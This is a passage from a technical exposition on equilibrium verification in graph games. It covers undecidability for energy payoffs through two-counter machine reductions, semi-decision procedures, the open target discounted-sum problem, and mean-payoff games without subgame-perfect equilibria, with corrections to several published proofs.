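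The proof needs energies that can grow without limit. If every player's energy were capped at a fixed level and any surplus were lost, a larger finite graph could record all the energy levels in its vertices. The energy game would then become a parity game, and the problem would be decidable.

### Running the game on a small machine

An example machine has three states: q₀, q₁ and a final state. In q₀ it adds 1 to counter 1 and goes to q₁. In q₁ it tests whether counter 1 is 0. If the counter is positive, the machine subtracts 1 and stays in q₁. If it is 0, the machine goes to the final state and halts. The run is q₀, q₁, q₁, final.

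In the game, suppose that both Keepers leave the start. When the token first reaches q₁, Keeper 1 and Auditor 1 each have an energy of 1. If Auditor 1 accepts, Keeper 1 can bring the token to the final vertex in several ways:

| Keeper 1's answers at q₁ | What happens | Profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "positive", then "zero" | both answers are true; Keeper 1 ends with 0 and wins | none: at q₁′ Auditor 1 has 0 and cannot pay to object |
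| "zero" at once | Auditor 1 arrives at q₁′ with 1 | Auditor 1 objects, keeps 0 and wins |
| "positive" twice, then "zero" | Keeper 1 falls to −1 and loses | Keeper 1 stays on s₁ |

Answering "positive" again only lowers Keeper 1's energy more. The first row gives a Nash equilibrium in which Witness loses, as it should for a machine that halts.

Changing one instruction, so that the machine returns to q₀ instead of q₁ after subtracting 1, makes the counter alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and the machine never halts. The graph still contains a path to the final vertex, through a false "zero" at q₁. But the counter is 1 at every visit to q₁, so Auditor 1 would always have the energy to object. No Nash equilibrium therefore takes this path, and Witness wins in every equilibrium.

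### Confirming no-answers

The problem is undecidable, but for Nash equilibria, a procedure can confirm the answer whenever it is no. This is because any Nash equilibrium in which a player loses can be replaced by a finite-memory one with the same payoffs for every player.

Let π be the outcome of the given equilibrium. Multiplying all rewards by a common denominator makes them integers without changing who wins. To replace π, we use Dickson's lemma, which states that every infinite sequence of lists of k natural numbers contains a list that is at least as large in every entry as an earlier one. We pick a vertex that π visits infinitely often and apply the lemma to the winners' energies at each visit after every loser's energy has dropped below 0. This gives two visits, at steps m < n, such that every winner has at least as much energy at step n as at step m.

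Following π up to step n and then repeating the part from m to n forever gives a lasso. On each repetition, every winner starts with at least as much energy as before, so their energy never drops below the values it had the first time, and they still win. The losers had already lost, so the lasso has the same winners as π.

The losers must also have no profitable deviation. Suppose player j loses on π and could deviate from it at some vertex. Since the original profile is an equilibrium, the other players can stop j from winning after the deviation. By a known result on zero-sum energy games, they can do so with a memoryless strategy. A machine with n states that follow the lasso and n more that carry out the punishments can therefore implement the whole profile.

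The procedure lists, in order of size, all deterministic Mealy machines that give moves to all players. For each one, it checks whether the resulting profile is a Nash equilibrium in which the chosen player loses. If such an equilibrium exists, the procedure finds one after finitely many steps. The Nash universal problem is therefore co-RE, and constrained existence, its existential counterpart, is RE.

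The search cannot stop at a bound computed from the game, since that would make the problem decidable. For example, if a machine halts only after a trillion steps, a losing equilibrium in its game has to follow all of those steps. The number of states in the Mealy machine must then be at least a trillion divided by the number of vertices.

### Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium

For a deterministic machine, the Nash check in this search takes polynomial time. The outcome is a lasso (a finite path followed by a repeating cycle), so an algorithm can find the losers. A player loses if their energy drops below 0 by the end of the first pass through the cycle, or if their rewards on the cycle add up to less than 0. For each loser j, the algorithm builds a graph whose nodes pair a vertex with a machine state. In this graph, j may take any edge and the others follow the machine. Player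 j has a profitable deviation exactly if the graph contains an infinite path on which j's energy never drops below 0, and a known algorithm for one-player energy games checks for such a path in polynomial time.

Brice and colleagues introduce a general method, the deviation game, which runs two copies of a game side by side. In one copy everyone follows the machine, and in the other a selected player may depart from it. Two players, called Adam and Eve, receive the selected player's payoff from the first and second copy respectively. The profile fails the check if and only if some path through the deviation game gives Eve more than Adam. For the subgame-perfect check, both copies may first follow any history together, even one the machine would never produce.

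In the three-vertex game with mean payoffs, the machine that threatens to move the token from b to c after one extra turn does not give a subgame-perfect profile. In the subgame-perfect version, the copies can first move together from a to b. Adam's copy then goes to c, for a payoff of 0, while Eve's copy stays on b, for a payoff of 1. The Nash version contains no such path, because the machine never takes the token to b and the owner of a gets 0 after moving there.

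Finding a path that is better for Eve is easy for most payoffs. With mean payoffs, the algorithm looks for a reachable cycle on which Eve's rewards add up to more than Adam's. With quantitative reachability, it looks for a path that reaches Eve's target without meeting Adam's first. For these payoffs, and for parity and discounted sums, checking either kind of equilibrium takes polynomial time. This also holds for nondeterministic machines, where the check is whether every profile that fits the machine is an equilibrium.

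Energy payoffs are the exception:

| Energy payoffs | Deterministic machine | Nondeterministic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nash check | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Subgame-perfect check | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

The hardness proof reduces from subset-sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers in a given list of natural numbers add up to exactly a target T. In the corresponding game, player 1 goes through the list and takes or skips each number, adding each number taken to player 2's energy. Player 2 then chooses between a left exit, which lowers player 2's energy by T, and a right exit, which lowers it by T + 1. Player 1 always gets 0 and cannot lose.

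The choice of exit matters only if player 2 has exactly T, because player 2 loses at both exits with less and wins at both with more. For the list 3, 5, 6 and the target 8, player 1 can take 3 and 5. If player 2 then plans to go right, the profile is not a Nash equilibrium, because going left would win. With the target 7, every profile is an equilibrium, because no selection sums to 7.

A one-state machine that allows all moves therefore passes the Nash check if and only if no selection reaches the target. For the subgame-perfect check, a deterministic machine is enough. It can fix player 1's choices in any way, as long as it sends player 2 to the right. The check includes the histories in which player 1 chooses differently, so it again covers every selection.

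These checks are in coNP because a failure has a short proof. Each pair of a vertex and a machine state has two thresholds: the most energy with which the selected player can still lose by following the machine, and the least with which they can win by departing from it. The profile fails if some history reaches a pair with an energy at which both outcomes are possible. The shortest such history may be exponentially long, because a very large reward can be written in a few digits. But Christoph Haase and co-authors showed in 2009 that deciding whether a single counter can reach a given value is in NP.

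### Subgame perfection: two players are enough

The five-player game also shows that the problem is undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria. When the machine halts, we let each Auditor object exactly when their energy is positive, instead of never objecting. An objection to a false answer then wins, so the threat to object is credible, and the profile is an equilibrium in every subgame.

Brice and colleagues prove a stronger result with only two players, whose energies are the two counters. Player 1 answers all the tests, and player 2 may object. An objection can lead to one of three dead ends: "safe", where neither player loses more energy; "ruin", where both players lose 1 on every turn; and "ruin 1", where only player 1 does.

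| Vertex | Who chooses | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| start | player 1 | stay forever, or begin the simulation |
| test of counter 1 | player 1 | answer "positive" and pay 1; or answer "zero": go to z₁ |
| z₁ | player 2 | accept; or object: go to a |
| a | player 1 | pay 1 and go to safe; or go to ruin |
| test of counter 2 | player 1 | answer "positive": go to p₂; or answer "zero": go to z₂ |
| z₂ | player 2 | accept; or object: pay 1 and go to ruin 1 |
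| p₂ | player 2 | accept and pay 1; or object: go to b |
| b | player 1 | go to ruin; or go to c |
| c | player 2 | go to safe; or pay 1 and go to ruin 1 |
| final state | no choice | stay forever; player 2 gets −1 on every turn |

Some subgame-perfect equilibrium makes player 2 lose exactly if the machine halts. Suppose first that there is such an equilibrium. Player 1 must win it, since player 1 could otherwise stay at the start. There are four possible false answers, and none can occur:

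- Counter 1 is 0 and player 1 answers "positive". Player 1's energy drops below 0, and player 1 loses.
- Counter 1 is positive and player 1 answers "zero". Player 2 can object. At a, player 1 can afford to go to safe and would lose in ruin, so player 1 goes to safe and player 2 wins.
- Counter 2 is positive and player 1 answers "zero". Player 2 can object, pay 1 and win in ruin 1.
- Counter 2 is 0 and player 1 answers "positive". Player 2 can object. At c, player 2 cannot afford ruin 1 and would go to safe, where both win. Player 1 knows this at b and goes to c rather than to ruin, so player 2 wins.

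All the answers are true, so player 2 can lose only at the final vertex, and the machine halts.

For the converse, player 2 must not be able to escape a true simulation by objecting to true answers. If counter 1 is 0 and player 2 objects, player 1 loses at a whatever they do, so they may choose ruin. If counter 2 is positive and player 2 objects at p₂, player 2 would win at c by either move, so they may plan to choose ruin 1. Player 1 then cannot win from b and may choose ruin there. An objection at z₂ when counter 2 is 0 uses energy that player 2 does not have. So each false objection makes player 2 lose, and each punishment is credible because the player who carries it out does no worse by doing so.

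The table differs from the published proof in one detail. In the proof, an objection at z₂ leads to safe instead of ruin 1. The proof does not consider that player 2 can then object with an energy of 0 and lose, while player 1 wins. For example, suppose a machine never halts and tests counter 2 and counter 1 in turn, with both always at 0. Player 1 can threaten to answer "positive" at the next test of counter 1 if player 2 accepts at z₂. Player 1 would then have lost, and could make player 2 lose too by answering "positive" at the next test of counter 2 and choosing ruin at b.

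This threat is credible if player 2 plans to object at z₁, because player 1 would then also lose after a true answer. Player 2 has no reason to change this plan, since they lose either way. The published game therefore has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which player 2 loses although the machine runs forever. If the objection leads to ruin 1, player 1 loses there too and prefers to stay at the start, which closes the gap.

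Adding a Leader who owns no vertex and has the same rewards as player 2 turns this into a rational verification problem, so subgame-perfect verification of energy games is undecidable even when Leader faces only two players. As with Nash equilibria, the answer is yes for machines that never halt, so the problem is not recursively enumerable.

### A punishment that requires counting

For Nash equilibria, the search for no-answers succeeds because finite memory is always enough. Brice shows that this fails for subgame-perfect equilibria, using a game with five vertices and three players:

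| Vertex | Owner | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| a (start) | player 1 | go to b or c |
| b | player 2 | return to a, everyone gets +1; or go to d, player 1 gets +1 |
| c | player 3 | return to a, everyone gets +1; or go to d, player 1 gets +1 |
| d | player 1 | stay, everyone gets −1; or go to e |
| e | player 1 | stay forever |

Players 2 and 3 always get the same rewards, so they win or lose together. Player 1 can make them lose as follows. The token goes from a to c and on to d, where player 1 has an energy of 1 and the others have 0. Player 1 keeps the token there for one more turn, which leaves player 1 with 0 and the others with −1, and then moves it to e.

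Player 3 might return to a instead of moving to d. Player 1 then goes to b, where player 2 is supposed to move to d. If player 2 also returns to a, player 1 goes to c again. After k returns, players 2 and 3 have an energy of k when the token reaches d, and player 1 has k + 1. Player 1 stays on d for exactly k + 1 more turns and then leaves, so the others lose and player 1 wins. Neither player 2 nor player 3 can avoid losing by deviating alone, because player 1 next goes to the other player's vertex, and that player moves to d. Since this works after every history, the profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which player 2 loses.

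No finite-memory subgame-perfect equilibrium makes player 2 lose. If one did, players 2 and 3 would also have to lose after every return to a, because otherwise the player who could return would have a profitable deviation. In particular, they would lose after n returns, where n is the number of states of the machine that implements the profile. Each then has energy n, so they lose only if the token stays on d for more than n turns. The machine must repeat a state during that time, and then it keeps the token on d forever. Player 1 also loses but could have won by moving to e, so the profile is not an equilibrium in that subgame.

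The difficulty does not arise with Nash equilibria. After player 3 deviates, the others can take the token to d and keep it there forever without counting. Player 1 also loses, but a Nash equilibrium allows such empty threats.

### Can any procedure confirm a losing subgame-perfect equilibrium?

A search through all finite-memory profiles can thus miss equilibria. In the five-vertex game, the search would run forever, although the answer follows from a short argument. Extending the search to programs that read the players' energies would cover this equilibrium, but such programs can simulate two-counter machines, and no procedure can confirm every equilibrium among them. For example, suppose a player could stay safe at the start but instead joins a simulation in which they lose if the machine halts. Whether this is an equilibrium depends on whether the machine runs forever, which no procedure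 can always confirm.

This rules out only one method. Brice states as an open problem whether constrained existence of subgame-perfect equilibria in energy games is RE, or equivalently whether the universal problem is co-RE. If the answer is no, then no procedure can confirm all the yes-answers or all the no-answers to subgame-perfect verification of energy games.

No answer seems to have appeared since. The closest recent work is *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*. It shows that constrained existence is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, when finite automata can sort plays into finitely many classes that determine each player's preferences. This result does not cover energy payoffs, because no finite automaton can track a total that may grow without limit.

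## Discounted payoffs: an open number problem

Energy games are undecidable because a player's running total can serve as a counter. With discounted sums, a player's position is also a number, the amount the rest of the play must still earn, and it can be any of infinitely many fractions. Nobody has found a way to compute with these fractions as with counters, or an algorithm that solves the games. The same difficulty arises in a question about a single sequence of numbers, with no players.

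### The target discounted-sum problem

Recall that the target discounted-sum problem is to decide, for rational numbers a, b, t and λ, whether some infinite sequence u₀, u₁, u₂, … of a's and b's satisfies

u₀ + λu₁ + λ²u₂ + … = t.

Jean-François Raskin raised this problem while studying automata that assign discounted sums to words. Boker and Henzinger gave the first analysis of it in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025), a revision of a 2015 paper they wrote with Jan Otop.

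With λ = 1/3, a = 0 and b = 1, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … reaches the target t = 3/8, because 1/3 + 1/27 + 1/243 + … = 3/8. No sequence reaches t = 3/4, because a sequence that starts with 1 has a discounted sum of at least 1, and one that starts with 0 has a discounted sum of at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2.

The same reasoning gives a search procedure. After we choose the first number u, the rest of the sequence must have the discounted sum (t − u)/λ, which becomes the new target. For λ = 1/3 this is 3(t − u). We choose 0 if the current target is at most 1/2 and 1 if it is between 1 and 3/2; otherwise we stop and answer no. Starting from 3/8, we choose 0 and get 9/8, then choose 1 and get 3/8 again, so the sequence repeats and the answer is yes. Starting from 1/4, we choose 0 and get 3/4, so the answer is no.

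The question for a and b has the same answer as the question for 0 and 1 with the target (t − a/(1 − λ))/(b − a). Subtracting a from every term lowers the sum by a/(1 − λ), and dividing every term by b − a then divides the sum by b − a.

### Solved and unsolved cases

With the numbers 0 and 1, a sequence that starts with 0 has a sum between 0 and λ/(1 − λ), and one that starts with 1 has a sum between 1 and 1/(1 − λ). If λ ≥ 1/2, these ranges touch or overlap. Choosing 1 whenever the remaining target is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, then keeps the remaining target between 0 and 1/(1 − λ). Every t in that range is therefore reachable, so the problem is easy.

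If λ < 1/2, there is a gap between the ranges, so at most one choice is possible at each step and at most one sequence reaches t. If the search ends in the gap or outside the range, the answer is no. If it returns to an earlier remaining target, the answer is yes. If it goes on forever without repeating, the answer is also yes, but no finite part of the search proves it. The search always finds a no answer in finitely many steps, so the problem is co-RE.

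The third possibility never occurs when λ = 1/n for a whole number n. The remaining target is then n(t − u), whose denominator is no larger than that of t. Only finitely many such fractions lie in the range, so the search has to end or repeat. Boker and Henzinger show that polynomial memory is enough to decide these cases.

The case λ = 2/5 is different, because the remaining target is (5/2)(t − u) and the division by 2 can make the denominator grow. Sums that start with 0 are at most 2/3, and sums that start with 1 lie between 1 and 5/3. For t = 1/2 the search passes through

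1/2, 5/4, 5/8, 25/16, 45/32, 65/64, 5/128, 25/256, 125/512, 625/1024, 3125/2048, 5385/4096, 6445/8192.

The last number, about 0.787, lies in the gap between 2/3 and 1, so the answer is no. The denominator doubled at every step, so the search could never have returned to an earlier value. If the search had stayed in range forever, a sequence that never repeats would have had a discounted sum of 1/2.

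This doubling makes it possible to decide whether t has a solution that eventually repeats. For λ = 2/5, once a remaining target has an even denominator, the denominator doubles at every step, so the sequence cannot repeat. While the denominator is odd, it does not grow, so the search can visit only finitely many fractions. The search therefore soon leaves the range, repeats a fraction or reaches an even denominator. Boker and Henzinger extend this argument to every rational λ and any finite set of numbers, and show that polynomial memory suffices. They also solve the version that asks for a finite sequence.

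No one knows yet whether a target can be reached by a sequence that never repeats. Boker and Henzinger do not know whether any rational target can be reached this way for λ = 2/5. If none can, their test for repeating solutions already decides every target for that λ.

They do rule out some sequences. Suppose t has denominator d and λ = 2/5. After n steps, the remaining target has a denominator of at most d·2ⁿ, so it is at least 1/(d·2ⁿ) if it is positive. Every 0 multiplies it by 5/2, so the next 1 must come within about n + log₂ d steps. The gaps in a sequence with 1s only at positions 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on grow faster than this, so its discounted sum is irrational.

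### Number expansions and Cantor sets

A sum of 0s and 1s discounted by λ is a number written in base 1/λ with only the digits 0 and 1. The base is 3 for λ = 1/3 and 5/2 for λ = 2/5, where each place is worth 2/5 of the place before it. In a whole-number base, the digits of every rational number eventually repeat, but in a base such as 5/2 they need not. Mathematicians know little about such expansions. Boker and Henzinger quote Nikita Sidorov as saying that "virtually nothing is known" about the standard expansion of 2/5 in base 3/2.

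For λ = 1/3, the search amounts to testing whether a point belongs to the Cantor set. This set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. If we multiply the sums by 2/3, they lie between 0 and 1, and the gap between 1/2 and 1 becomes the middle third. The target 3/8 becomes 1/4, which is in the Cantor set. The target 3/4 becomes 1/2, which is removed in the first step.

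Removing the middle fifth instead leaves two pieces, each 2/5 as long as the original, which corresponds to λ = 2/5. The target 1/2 then becomes the point 3/10. The search above shows that this point remains after twelve rounds and is removed in the thirteenth. An algorithm for the target discounted-sum problem would decide whether any given rational point belongs to the set that remains after infinitely many rounds.

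Boker and Henzinger also connect the problem to maps that are linear on each of several intervals, since each step of the search applies such a map to the remaining target. In the plane, it is undecidable whether repeatedly applying such a map takes one given point to another. On the line, the decidability of this question is open. If the target discounted-sum problem is undecidable, so is the question on the line.

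### Turning the number problem into a game

To show that the games are at least as hard as the number problem, Brice and colleagues build a three-player game from the numbers a, b, t and λ. The version below uses slightly different rewards from theirs. Chooser picks the sequence but is indifferent between sequences. High earns the sequence's discounted sum, and Low earns the negative of that sum.

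| Vertex | Owner | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ (start) | High | exit: High gets tλ² and Chooser gets 1; or go to s₂ |
| s₂ | Low | exit: Low gets −tλ and Chooser gets 1; or go to A |
| A and B | Chooser | go to A: High gets a and Low gets −a; or go to B: High gets b and Low gets −b |

All other rewards are 0, and after an exit the token stays where it is forever. Chooser's first pick comes two steps after the start, so if the sequence has discounted sum S, High gets λ²S and Low gets −λ²S. High's exit is worth tλ² when discounted to the start of the game. Low's exit comes one step later, so its reward of −tλ is worth −tλ².

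Chooser gets more than 0 if somebody exits and exactly 0 otherwise. Suppose some Nash equilibrium gives Chooser 0. Then nobody exits, and neither High nor Low would gain by exiting, so S ≥ t and −S ≥ −t. So S = t, and the sequence solves the number problem.

Conversely, suppose some sequence has discounted sum t, Chooser follows it, and High and Low stay in. High and Low would get the same by exiting, and Chooser gets 0 whatever sequence they pick, so nobody can gain by deviating. This remains true after every history, so the profile is also subgame-perfect. For both kinds of equilibrium, Chooser gets more than 0 in every equilibrium exactly when no sequence has discounted sum t.

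The published proof contains a sign error. It requires an equilibrium that gives the third player less than 0, but the play it constructs gives that player λ²/(1 − λ), which is positive. Reversing that player's rewards repairs the argument, as does using the rewards in the table.

Brice's thesis gives a simpler game for the constrained existence problem. One player picks the sequence and always gets 0, and a second player, who owns no vertex, receives the sum. Every profile is an equilibrium, so asking whether some equilibrium gives the second player at least t and at most t is the number problem. The universal threshold problem can impose only one bound, on one player, so the larger game uses the two exits to enforce both inequalities.

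Not every easy case of the number problem is easy for games. The number problem is trivial for λ = 2/3, but Boker and Henzinger point out that it becomes hard again if every second term has to be 0, because the discount from one choice to the next is then (2/3)² = 4/9. A game graph can impose this rule with an extra vertex of reward 0 between consecutive choices. Games with λ = 2/3 are therefore at least as hard as the number problem with λ = 4/9, which is unsolved.

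### Confirming that every equilibrium passes

Nobody knows an algorithm for the universal threshold problem, but Brice and colleagues give a procedure that confirms the answer whenever it is yes. It relies on late rewards having little effect on payoffs. Let R be the largest absolute value of any reward and let M = R/(1 − λ). After n moves, the remaining rewards change a player's payoff by at most Mλⁿ, so a player who has collected the discounted sum D so far will have a final payoff between D − Mλⁿ and D + Mλⁿ.

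The procedure searches for a bad equilibrium, meaning one that gives the chosen player i at most t. It lists all histories in order of length and builds a tree in which a node at depth n fixes the moves after the first n histories. Each node is a partial strategy profile, and each infinite branch is a complete one. Every node has finitely many children because every vertex of the game graph has finitely many outgoing edges.

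The procedure cuts a branch as soon as one of two things is certain:

- The payoff is too high. The partial profile fixes the first n moves of the outcome, player i has collected D on them, and D − Mλⁿ > t. Player i then gets more than t however the profile continues.
- Somebody can gain by deviating. Two histories of n moves share a beginning. After it, one follows the partial profile, and in the other only player j departs from the profile. Player j has collected D on the first and D′ on the second, and D′ − D > 2Mλⁿ. The deviation is then profitable whatever happens later.

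For Nash equilibria, the first of the two histories must follow the profile from the start of the game. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the shared beginning can be any history.

A bad equilibrium is never cut, since each test succeeds only on profiles that are not bad equilibria. Every other profile is eventually cut. If the profile gives player i more than t, D approaches that payoff while Mλⁿ shrinks to 0, so the first test succeeds for some n. If player j has a profitable deviation, D′ − D approaches a positive number while 2Mλⁿ shrinks to 0, so the second test succeeds for some n.

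If the answer to the universal problem is yes, the cut tree therefore has no infinite branch. Since every node has finitely many children, the tree is finite by Kőnig's lemma, so the procedure finishes building it and answers yes. If the answer is no, some bad equilibrium gives an infinite branch, and the procedure runs forever. The universal threshold problem is therefore RE for both kinds of equilibrium.

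In a small example, one player moves the token between two vertices, A and B, and collects 1 on every move to A and 0 on every move to B. Let λ = 1/2 and t = 3/2, so that M = 2. A strategy that moves to A on its first three moves has collected at least 7/4 after four moves. The first test cuts it there, because 7/4 − 2/16 > 3/2. A strategy that moves to B within the first three moves collects at least 1/4 less than always moving to A. The second test cuts it after at most five moves, because 1/4 > 4/32. All branches end, so every equilibrium has a payoff above 3/2.

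Even here the tree can be large. There are 31 histories of at most four moves, each with two possible next moves, which gives about two billion partial profiles if no branch is cut earlier. In general, nobody knows how to compute the tree's depth in advance. A computable bound on the depth would make the problem decidable, because a tree that exceeded it would prove that the answer is no.

Brice and colleagues print the first test as D > t − Mλⁿ, but it should be D > t + Mλⁿ. At the root, where n = 0 and D = 0, the printed test succeeds whenever t < M, so the procedure would immediately answer yes to almost every question. Brice's thesis has the correct sign in the proof for Nash equilibria but the wrong one in the proof for subgame-perfect equilibria.

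### Why the inequality has to be strict

The first test works because a payoff is bad when it is at most t. This is a closed condition, meaning payoffs that satisfy it cannot converge to one that violates it. A payoff that violates it exceeds t by some positive amount, so finitely many moves are enough to show the violation.

Suppose we asked instead whether every equilibrium pays at least t. A bad payoff would then be one below t, and the procedure would have to cut branches whose payoff is exactly t. In the small game with t = 2, the only equilibrium outcome is to move to A forever, which pays exactly 2, so the answer is yes. But after n moves along this outcome the player could still move to B, and the final payoff could be anything from 2 − 2/2ⁿ to 2. No finite number of moves rules out a payoff below 2, so the procedure never cuts the branch and never gives an answer.

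For the original question of whether every equilibrium has a payoff greater than 2, the same branch is a real counterexample, and the procedure correctly keeps it.

The second test depends on the same property. In an equilibrium, a deviation may gain exactly 0 but no more, so every violation can be detected after finitely many moves.

### Confirming that some equilibrium fails

For energy games, a search through all finite-memory profiles confirms every no-answer to the Nash problem. One can run the same search with discounted sums, and checking each profile is fast. In the deviation game described earlier, one subtracts Adam's rewards from Eve's and looks for a play with a positive discounted sum. If there is one, there is also one that follows a path of k steps to a cycle of ℓ steps and repeats that cycle, where k and ℓ are at most the number of vertices. If the path has the discounted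 sum x and one pass through the cycle has the discounted sum y, the condition is

x + λᵏy/(1 − λ^ℓ) > 0,

and an algorithm can test it in polynomial time.

The search finds every bad equilibrium that needs only finite memory, but there may be others that need infinite memory. In the game with High and Low, a finite-memory Chooser always produces a sequence that eventually settles into a repeating pattern. If the only sequence that reaches t never does so, the search runs for ever without finding the bad equilibrium. Boker and Henzinger leave open whether such a t exists for λ = 2/5.

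For Nash equilibria, this obstacle disappears when λ = 1/n. A play of a discounted-sum game is still a Nash outcome exactly when, from every vertex v it visits, the rest of the play gives the owner of v a discounted sum of at least the punishment value p(v). Earlier rewards do not matter, because they are the same whether or not the owner deviates at v.

An algorithm can therefore follow a play and record, for each player, the minimum payoff that player needs from the rest of the play. If player j needs D and collects r on the next move, j needs (D − r)/λ afterwards. If the token then reaches a vertex v of player j, the need rises to p(v) if p(v) is higher. The play fails if any player's need exceeds M. For the chosen player i, the algorithm also records the maximum payoff i may receive from the rest of the play if i's total is to stay at or below t.

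When λ = 1/n, dividing by λ means multiplying by the whole number n, so the denominators of the needs stay bounded. Needs below −M impose no condition, so the algorithm can replace them by −M. This leaves only finitely many values, and finding a bad equilibrium becomes a search for an infinite path in a finite graph, so the Nash universal threshold problem is decidable for these discount factors. For other values of λ, the denominators can grow without limit, as they do in the search for 1/2 with λ = 2/5.

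### The random version

Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) solved a version of the number problem in which a finite Markov chain generates the sequence. The chain is a finite graph with a whole number on each edge and fixed probabilities at each vertex for choosing the next edge. The task is to compute the probability that the discounted sum of the numbers along a random path is exactly t.

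Suppose, for example, that λ = 1/3 and the chain starts with a coin toss. On heads it produces 0, 1, 0, 1, … forever, and on tails it produces only 0s. If the toss itself adds nothing and takes no time, the sum is exactly 3/8 with probability 1/2. If the chain instead tosses a coin for every term, that probability is 0, because only one sequence has the sum 3/8.

The case of the numbers 0 and 1 with λ < 1/2 shows why the random version is easier. At most one sequence has discounted sum t. A finite chain can give a single infinite sequence positive probability only if, from some point on, each next number is certain. Since the chain has finitely many vertices, the sequence then becomes periodic. Solutions that never become periodic have probability 0, so an algorithm can ignore them.

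The general case is harder because many sequences may reach the same target. Bertrand and colleagues divide these sequences by whether they have finitely or infinitely many different suffix sums, which are the remaining targets of the search above. They prove that, in every finite Markov chain, the sequences with infinitely many have total probability 0. A finite automaton can recognise the others, and a standard method then gives the probability that the chain produces one of them. The running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and in the numerical values of the rewards and of the denominators of λ and t, so it can be exponential in the number of digits of those values.

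This does not settle the original problem, which asks whether any solution exists, including one with infinitely many suffix sums. No finite chain produces solutions of that kind with positive probability.

The same difficulty arises when a player makes some of the choices and the others are random. Bertrand and colleagues compute the highest probability of hitting t with finite memory. They give an example in which a player with infinite memory can hit t with probability 1, but every finite-memory strategy hits it with probability 0. Finding the highest probability without a limit on memory remains open, because the original number problem is the special case with no random choices.

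In September 2026, Bertrand and colleagues described the original problem as still open, and no solution seems to have appeared since. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) picks out results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October collection of 722 manuscripts. These include a proof of the unique games conjecture and a faster method for multiplying matrices, but not a solution to the target discounted-sum problem.

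## When no equilibrium exists

A claim about all equilibria of a game is true if the game has none. Games with energy or discounted-sum payoffs always have equilibria, but some mean-payoff games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. For such a game, the answer to the subgame-perfect universal threshold problem is yes for every player and threshold.

### A game without a subgame-perfect equilibrium

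The standard example has two players and four vertices:

| Vertex | Owner | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| a (start) | player 1 | leave for c; or pass to b |
| b | player 2 | leave for d; or pass back to a |
| c | player 1 | stay forever; both players get 1 on every turn |
| d | player 2 | stay forever; both players get 2 on every turn |

Each pass gives player 1 a reward of 0 and player 2 a reward of 3. Since a finite number of passes does not affect a mean payoff, the game has only three possible results. The players get (1, 1) if player 1 leaves, (2, 2) if player 2 leaves, and (0, 3) if they pass forever.

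Brice and colleagues use this game to show that subgame-perfect equilibria can fail to exist. Suppose that it had one. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. After every history that ends on a or b, somebody eventually leaves. Otherwise player 1 would get 0, and could get 1 by leaving at the next visit to a.
2. Player 1 never plans to leave. Suppose player 1 did plan to leave after some history, for a payoff of 1, and consider what would happen if player 1 passed instead. By step 1, somebody would leave later. If that were player 2, player 1 would get 2, so passing would be a profitable deviation. If it were player 1, player 2 would get 1, but could get 2 by leaving as soon as the token reached b.
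3. By steps 1 and 2, player 2 eventually leaves, for a payoff of 2. But player 1 always passes, so player 2 could get 3 by always passing too.

Applying the negotiation function repeatedly gives the same result. The demands at a and b start at 1 and 2, rise to 2 and 2, and then to 2 and 3. No play can meet these last demands, so both then rise to +∞.

The game does have Nash equilibria. The punishment values are 1 at a and 2 at b, so in equilibrium player 1 can leave at once, or player 2 can leave at any visit to b. Player 1 leaves at once if player 2 threatens to pass, but that threat is empty because player 2 would do better to leave.

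We now add a Leader who owns no vertex and gets a reward of 0 on every edge. Leader's payoff is always 0, so the claim "Leader gets more than 1" is false. Subgame-perfect rational verification accepts it because there is no rational response that could serve as a counterexample. For the same reason, it would accept the claim that Leader gets more than a million. Nash verification rejects both claims.

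Brice and colleagues call this problem the "temptation of chaos". It is more serious in synthesis, where an algorithm searching for a program that passes could return one that leads the other players into a game with no equilibrium.

### Where equilibria always exist

Among the five kinds of payoff, this can happen to a finite-memory program only with mean payoffs and subgame-perfect responses. Three existence theorems cover the other cases:

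- Win-or-lose payoffs. Erich Grädel and Michael Ummels proved in 2008 that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists if each player's set of winning plays is Borel. This means that one can build the set from sets of the form "all plays that begin with the history h", using complements and countable unions. Parity goals have this form. So do energy goals, because a player wins if infinitely many conditions hold, each of which concerns only a finite history.
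- Continuous payoffs. A payoff is continuous if any two plays that agree for long enough have payoffs as close together as one likes. Brihaye, Bruyère, Meunier and Raskin proved in 2015 that games with continuous payoffs have subgame-perfect equilibria. This covers discounted sums and quantitative reachability.
- Nash equilibria with mean payoffs. These always exist, as the optimal strategies against a coalition showed earlier.

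Brice applies these theorems to the product game, which is of the same kind as the original, so every finite-memory program has a rational response in these cases.

Continuity is enough to guarantee an equilibrium, by a limit argument. We cut the game off after n moves, fix how the players continue from there, and solve the first n moves by backward induction. For large n, players can gain only a little by deviating from the resulting profile in the full game, because moves after step n barely affect a continuous payoff. As n grows, we can choose a subsequence of these profiles in which the move after each history eventually stops changing. By continuity, no player can gain by deviating from the limiting profile.

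The last step fails for mean payoffs. Suppose we cut off the four-vertex game after many passes, after which the players pass forever. At the last visit to b, player 2 passes, for a payoff of 3. At the visit to a just before it, player 1 therefore leaves, and at the visit to b before that, player 2 leaves. At every earlier visit to a, player 1 passes, and at every earlier visit to b, player 2 can do no better than leave. As the cut-off moves later, so do the exceptional moves at the end, and they are absent from the limit. There, player 1 always passes and player 2 always leaves, so player 2 can gain 1 by passing forever.

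The restriction to finite memory matters for Nash responses too. In Brice's example, one player chooses how long to wait before handing the token to Leader. After a wait of k turns, Leader repeats a cycle that rewards the player on k turns out of k + 1. The player's mean payoff is then k/(k + 1), or 0 if the player waits forever. Waiting one more turn always raises this payoff, so no best response exists, and Leader's strategy passes Nash verification automatically. Leader needs infinite memory to remember k, so no Mealy machine describes this strategy. Brice labels the example a discounted-sum game, but it works only with mean payoffs. Discounted sums are continuous, and the limit argument for continuous payoffs holds for any strategy of Leader.

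### Responses that are as rational as possible

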